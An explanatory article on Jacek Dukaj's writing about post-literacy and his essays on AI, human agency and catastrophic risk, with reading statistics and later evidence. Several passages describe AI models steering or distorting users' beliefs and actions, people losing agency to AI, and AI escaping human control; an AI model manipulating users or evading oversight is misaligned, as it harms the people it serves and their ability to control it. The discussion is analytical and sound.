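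In *Czym jest i do czego służy nam pismo?*, Chibner makes the fullest case for writing. Written words can be detached from the person who wrote them, so readers can return to a claim, test it and argue with it. She credits writing with abstract concepts, logic, scientific objectivity, codes of law, tax records and religions of the book. She also observes that people write more in the internet age than they did twenty years earlier.

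Much of this fits Dukaj's own view. He also thinks that writing created the literate mind, and he concedes that the number of texts is growing, though he would answer that text messages do not train people to think as treatises do. Chibner's list still exposes a gap in Dukaj's theory. Dukaj treats writing as a way to pass on experience and shows that other media do this with less effort, but people also use writing to state rules and arguments, which are not experiences. Even a recording that perfectly conveys what a flood is like cannot set the water level at which an insurer has to pay. Strachowski touches on the same weakness when he objects to setting experience against understanding, since the two are hard to separate. Dukaj's best reply would be that machines will look after the rules, which is the loss of agency he predicts.

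Strachowski adds that using a printed book to announce the end of writing is inconsistent, and wonders whether it might be a perverse declaration of faith in the written word. Gorliński-Kucik suggests that the book's jumps and associations imitate a post-literate text as far as print allows.

### What the figures show

Reading habits in Poland have hardly changed since Dukaj wrote. The Polish National Library's April 2026 report, *Stan czytelnictwa książek w Polsce w 2025 roku* (Chymkowski, Koryś and Zasacka), found that 41 per cent of people aged fifteen and over had read at least one book in the past year. The figure was 42 per cent in 2014 and has varied between 34 and 43 per cent since. Only 7 per cent had read seven or more books, the same as the year before. Young people still read books. Among those aged fifteen to eighteen, 56 per cent had read at least one, compared with 28 per cent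 of people over seventy, though many of the teenagers have to read for school. Public libraries lent 0.6 per cent more volumes in 2025 than in 2024, according to GUS's *Public libraries in 2025*.

Reading one book a year is a very low bar, and it doesn't measure how well people read. The evidence on reading ability is more favourable to Dukaj. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022–23. *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need?* (International Education News, 2024) reports that, of the 27 that had also taken part in the previous round, which began in 2011, only Finland and Denmark improved in literacy, while the rest stagnated or declined. Eight improved in mathematics, so the problem seems to affect reading more.

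Poland's score fell by 31 points, one of the steepest drops, and 39 per cent of Polish adults had difficulties with literacy, according to IBE, the country's educational research institute. But the OECD's *Insights and Interpretations* (2024) warns that an unusually high share of Polish respondents answered in odd patterns, so some of the drop may reflect how people took the test.

The survey measures skill, not the causes of its decline. The OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) attributes part of the decline in some countries to a growing share of foreign-born adults, which has nothing to do with video or smartphones. The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* shows that the decline was largest among the weakest readers and people with little schooling. Dukaj describes a whole civilisation moving on to easier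 media, but these results look more like a widening gap between people who read well and people who don't. Those who fall behind are also at a disadvantage. In the foreword to *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026), the OECD says that work, technology and daily life demand more and more skill, which is hard to reconcile with Dukaj's claim that people can now get on without reading.

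### Machines that learned from text

AI is the greatest difficulty for the forecast, because large language models, the technology closest to Dukaj's Logos, have given writing a new use. These models, which power today's chatbots, were trained mainly on written text, and people mostly use them by typing and reading.

*Po piśmie* comes closest to an answer in a passage that Chibner quotes. Dukaj says that computers still need text, in the form of tags, keywords and descriptions, only because programs cannot understand pictures and sound, and that once they can, the need for the written word will disappear. Programs have since become good at interpreting pictures and recordings, but the need has not disappeared. His example of the machine-written novel also depends on a network that learned from text, but he doesn't ask what this means for a culture that is supposed to be leaving text behind.

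His critics have not settled the matter either. Chibner makes a good start by remarking that people write more than before, but she doesn't discuss how machines learn. Kucharczyk lists programs that write literary and scholarly texts among the signs that Dukaj was right, but doesn't ask why they produce text. Zawojski comes closest, since he regards writing with AI as what Dukaj would call writing "after writing", but he doesn't develop the point into an argument. He wrote his own book without AI and thinks it may be the last he writes that way.

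One could argue on Dukaj's behalf that if programs read the long documents and draft the replies, text may go on multiplying while fewer people practise the kind of thinking that writing once taught them. This would suit his idea of the tool that displaces its user. But it would differ from the book's forecast, because writing would keep its place while people lost their role in it. The cause would also have to be different, since Dukaj expects new media to replace writing because they carry experience more directly, and a chatbot's answer carries nobody's experience.

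## Public essays on AI, human agency and catastrophic risk (2021–2026)

Two years after *Po piśmie*, Dukaj asked what people would still decide for themselves once machines reasoned better than they did. In *Sztuczna inteligencja – koniec naszej podmiotowości?* ("Artificial Intelligence: The End of Our Agency?"), Dukaj (2021) expects people to hand over their decisions willingly. The Kongres Obywatelski (Civic Congress), a Polish forum for public debate, published the essay in December 2021 and reissued it in February 2022. In December 2023 it published a second essay, in which Dukaj asks whether democracies can prevent a global catastrophe.

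### Four stages of AI

Dukaj sees computers as a late step in the much older growth of Logos, reasoning outside human heads. The first stage was language, which let people name things, discuss a plan before carrying it out, and share their models of the world. The second was writing, which let symbols outlast whoever made them. People could apply written rules to the symbols without knowing what they meant, as a pupil does in long division, and reach results that nobody had thought of. In the third stage, a machine follows the rules instead of a person. In the fourth, machines compute with symbols that model people.

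The physicist Andrzej Dragan rejected the idea behind this scheme in "The End of Man", a filmed debate with Dukaj. According to an automatic summary on TubeGraph, Dukaj defined intelligence as operations on symbols. He accepted that this covers the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Dragan called this nonsense and defined intelligence as the ability to see analogies or, more precisely, to compress data. Dragan's definition is more useful for comparing minds and programs because compression can be measured. But Dukaj's argument depends only on the claim that rule-following outside human heads produces answers people rely on, whether or not it is called intelligence.

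The fourth stage is the dangerous one. Dukaj argues that a model has power over the person it describes because people know themselves poorly, while data about them reveal patterns that make their behaviour predictable and so open to steering. He adds that people cannot change these patterns even after learning about them. This goes too far, since some smokers quit after learning what triggers their cravings. Predicting behaviour also doesn't guarantee control over it, just as forecasters can predict the weather without being able to change it.

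### An argument without a villain

The core of the essay is a short argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI's advice is better than anything a person would decide alone, and people know this.
2. They therefore follow it. They remain free to refuse, but this is only the freedom to make a mistake, like that of the boy in the Polish saying who lets his ears freeze to spite his mother.
3. After two or three generations, people follow AI by reflex, as drivers already follow satellite navigation.
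4. Technology changes people's values as well as their habits, so these later generations see nothing wrong.
5. People therefore lose their agency, and nobody minds.

Dukaj rules out conspiracies, tyrants and malicious machines. He thinks the process is well under way. Companies run on procedures in which people are replaceable parts, Tinder suggests partners, and gadgets programme people's sleep. In his view, people hide the loss from themselves by feeling free in small things, such as fashion or which football club to support, or by identifying with film and game heroes who change the world single-handed.

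He expected programs like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to take over these fictions too, writing stories that people would find increasingly human. There is some early support for this. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers were more likely to think ChatGPT's poems were written by a human than poems by well-known poets, and rated ChatGPT's poems higher. But the study tested short poems, which are very different from the addictive stories he had in mind.

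The first premise depends on what "better" means. Dukaj explains "rational" as profitable, right and effective, but a profitable decision may not be right. Doctors can usually establish whether a treatment lengthens lives. There is no comparable measure for choosing a career or a spouse, because so much depends on what the person wants. In some of Dukaj's own examples, well-being isn't even the goal. He says companies use data to make entertainment as absorbing as possible, which benefits them but may not benefit viewers.

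Dukaj's comparison with navigation doesn't fully support his argument, because a driver who follows every instruction has still chosen the destination. People could let AI decide how to achieve all their goals and still keep their agency, as long as they kept choosing the goals. Dukaj answers this objection with an example about voting.

### Letting a program vote

Dukaj reports that Harari and the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek have proposed leaving political choices to algorithms. He first makes the case for this. Campaigns bombard voters with memes, false news and psychological tricks, until some cannot explain why they voted as they did. A voter could instead set up a program in a calm moment and let it choose. Because the program would feel no fear or anger, it would follow the voter's settled convictions more faithfully than the voter would. On this view, handing a decision to AI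 can increase a person's agency.

Then he asks where those settled convictions would come from. If AI has guided the voter's work, friendships and leisure for years, it has helped form the convictions that the program consults. This answers the point about the driver, because AI would influence the destination as well as the route. But it also weakens his own first premise, that AI decides better. Once AI shapes what people want, "better" advice just means advice that satisfies wants AI helped create, which makes the premise almost empty.

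Parents, teachers and newspapers shape convictions too, and few people conclude from this that adults have no agency. AI's influence would have to differ in degree, perhaps because AI is harder to escape or to compare with anything else. Dukaj doesn't say how much influence would remove a person's agency. He also doesn't mention the more ordinary danger that whoever owns or hacks the program could change the vote without manipulating anyone's emotions.

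Dukaj's claim that agency has been shrinking since the invention of language is doubtful as well. He says people today would look like automata to a Polish nobleman of the sixteenth or seventeenth century. But most of the nobleman's countrymen were peasants, and many were serfs who owed their lord labour and could not leave without his consent. Their descendants decide far more about their own lives than they did.

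There is now some evidence on whether people mind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though these were more common when users discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users rated the potentially distorting conversations more highly than others, as Dukaj would expect. But ratings fell below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's judgment in place of their own, for instance by sending messages it had drafted, so some people do mind, at least afterwards. However, these users all grew up before chatbots, and Dukaj's forecast is about their grandchildren.

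*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also describes humans losing control without a malicious machine, but it starts from institutions. States, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, and people have fewer means to object. Dukaj expects people who lose their agency to be healthy, prosperous and possibly happy. That assumes AI and its owners will keep serving people who no longer have any power over them, and he gives no reason why they would.

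### The student, the virus and the world government

In *Uratować ludzkość czy zachować wartości?* ("Save Humanity or Keep Our Values?", December 2023), Dukaj calls democratic procedures the main obstacle to solving global problems such as climate change and the spread of dangerous technologies. Voters would have to accept sacrifices now for the future of all humanity, based on reasoning that most of them must take on trust. The sacrifices would also be unequal. He imagines people in poor countries hearing that the rich will give up their second holiday flight of the year while the poor remain farmers and sweatshop workers. He says authoritarian China wants growth as much as democratic India does, though its rulers would not have to override a democratic process.

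His main example combines AI with genetic engineering. Building an atomic bomb takes the resources of a state, and nobody can do it quickly and in secret. But soon, he writes, a first-year chemistry student will be able to buy a simple kit online and, with AI's help, make a virus in a garage that could kill billions. This is a case of the containment problem, or how to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had popularized the term three months earlier with *The Coming Wave*. Dukaj finds the problem especially hard for AI, because a program is pure information. He says the only sensible answers so far assume a world government with practically totalitarian power that would watch everyone on Earth and could intervene anywhere at once.

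Nick Bostrom (2019) had described much the same dilemma in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials, and Dukaj's example of the student is a biological version of it. Bostrom argues that a civilisation could survive such a discovery only with much better preventive policing, much stronger global governance or both. In an extreme form of this policing, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. But he doesn't claim that the urn definitely contains a black ball, and he discusses the danger that a tyrant would take over the surveillance. Dukaj's short essay has little room for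 such qualifications, so his conclusion sounds more certain than Bostrom's.

Less drastic measures already exist. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, and AI companies train their models to refuse help with weapons. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents. Elected politicians passed it, which is some evidence that democracies can make such rules. Dukaj could reply that some attackers will get past these measures, and that one failure is enough when a virus can kill billions. That is a serious point, but a totalitarian government would make mistakes too. Each obstacle also reduces the number of people who could carry out such an attack, which matters a great deal if very few of them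 want to.

The student may also need more than instructions. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had beginners attempt laboratory tasks like those involved in producing a virus. Those with AI help were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those with only the internet. This is limited comfort, because AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025.

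### Voters who no longer think in writing

Dukaj's pessimism about voters comes from his theory of post-literacy. He argues that understanding a danger like AI requires "thinking in writing", or following long chains of cause and effect through abstractions, symbols and numbers. The public finds this harder every year, while politicians campaign almost entirely through pictures, sound and emotion. Anyone can grasp the threat of Russian troops near the border or rising prices in a shop, but connecting average temperatures with human actions takes graphs, statistics and some idea of how complex systems behave. He thinks 99 per cent of people never make that effort. They could rely on experts instead, but they no longer trust elites. Dukaj has some sympathy with this distrust because he thinks wealth and power are becoming more concentrated.

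The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good counterexample. Few voters probably understood how the gases in refrigerators and spray cans destroy the ozone layer, but democracies and dictatorships agreed to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Industry found substitutes fairly cheaply, which made agreement much easier than it is for fossil fuels or the most powerful AI. How much people have to give up may therefore matter more than whether voters understand the science.

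These suspicious voters are also rather unlike the people in the 2021 essay, who follow better advice by reflex. Dukaj doesn't mention the difference, but the two accounts are compatible, because good directions help the driver straight away, whereas cutting emissions or giving up a profitable technology mostly helps other people later.

The essay ends with a choice that Dukaj leaves open. People could give up their agency and freedom, let global technocrats make decisions regardless of what voters think, and live under constant observation. Or they could keep the traditional values of the West and risk extinction. He compares this to Greek tragedy, where neither option is good. In the past, separate societies faced such choices. Some kept their values and died, while others changed them and survived. He calls this a Darwinian chess of cultures, and compares the present to roulette because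 humanity as a whole can bet on only one number.

The first option may not be available. Dukaj describes technological progress as a path without alternatives, and according to TubeGraph he told Dragan that only a catastrophe that returned humanity to the Stone Age could stop the rise of AI. If so, a world government might take away people's freedom and still fail to contain the technology. He also doesn't explain who would found it, or why rival powers that refuse much smaller sacrifices would submit to it.

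### AI out of control

In his earlier lecture on art, Dukaj mentioned godlike supercomputers that seize the world, but set them aside. The 2021 essay is about AI that works as intended. By December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, he was also naming AI that escapes human control as a possible cause of extinction, without explaining the change.

Neither essay discusses alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The omission hardly affects the first essay, because Dukaj's worry there is AI that faithfully gives people what they want. It is a real gap in the second, because alignment could address runaway AI without a world government. But alignment would not be enough to stop the student, who needs only one capable model that follows anyone's instructions.

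The December 2023 essay appears to be Dukaj's latest published essay on AI risk. The debate with Dragan dates from about the same time or a little later, since the speakers treat the late-2023 approval of a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease as recent. In TubeGraph's summary, Dukaj pictures people as subordinate to non-human beings and thinks it inevitable that genetic changes will eventually turn them into something other than *Homo sapiens*.

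Digital Poland Foundation's *Leaders of new technologies in Poland. Meet the Digital Shapers 2024* (2025) later honoured both debaters in its "visionary" category, Dukaj for discussing and anticipating the development of AI and its effect on culture and society. Dukaj's recent appearances in Britain were about *Ice*. He discussed it with his translator, Ursula Phillips, at the British Library on 6 November 2025 (dukaj.pl, *Jacek Dukaj and Ursula Phillips discuss Ice in London*). They appeared together again in August 2026, when the main topic was how to translate his invented and archaic Polish words into English (Book Institute, *Jacek Dukaj at the Edinburgh International Book Festival*, 2026).

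### How the forecasts have fared

In an undated interview that TubeGraph summarises, Dukaj discusses an exhibition at the Planet Lem centre in Kraków, based on an old project of his. Avatars and digital beings had seemed odd when he planned it, but had since become so ordinary that the idea was a cliché.

Dukaj's forecast that people will follow AI by reflex would take two or three generations to come true, so it is far too early to judge. A forecast he made in 2023 is easier to check. He expected programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to be followed by AI that makes discoveries by itself, in "intuitive leaps" towards new scientific theories.

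Events in mathematics bore out the first part within three years. In *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours with a computer-checked proof. It also reported a dispute over credit, in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification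 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach until near the end, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

"By itself" is thus slightly too strong for the Riemann proof and disputed for Navier–Stokes, but AI clearly does make major discoveries. The second part of the forecast is still open. Both proofs settle questions that mathematicians had already asked, whereas developing a new scientific theory also requires finding the right questions and explaining something about the world.
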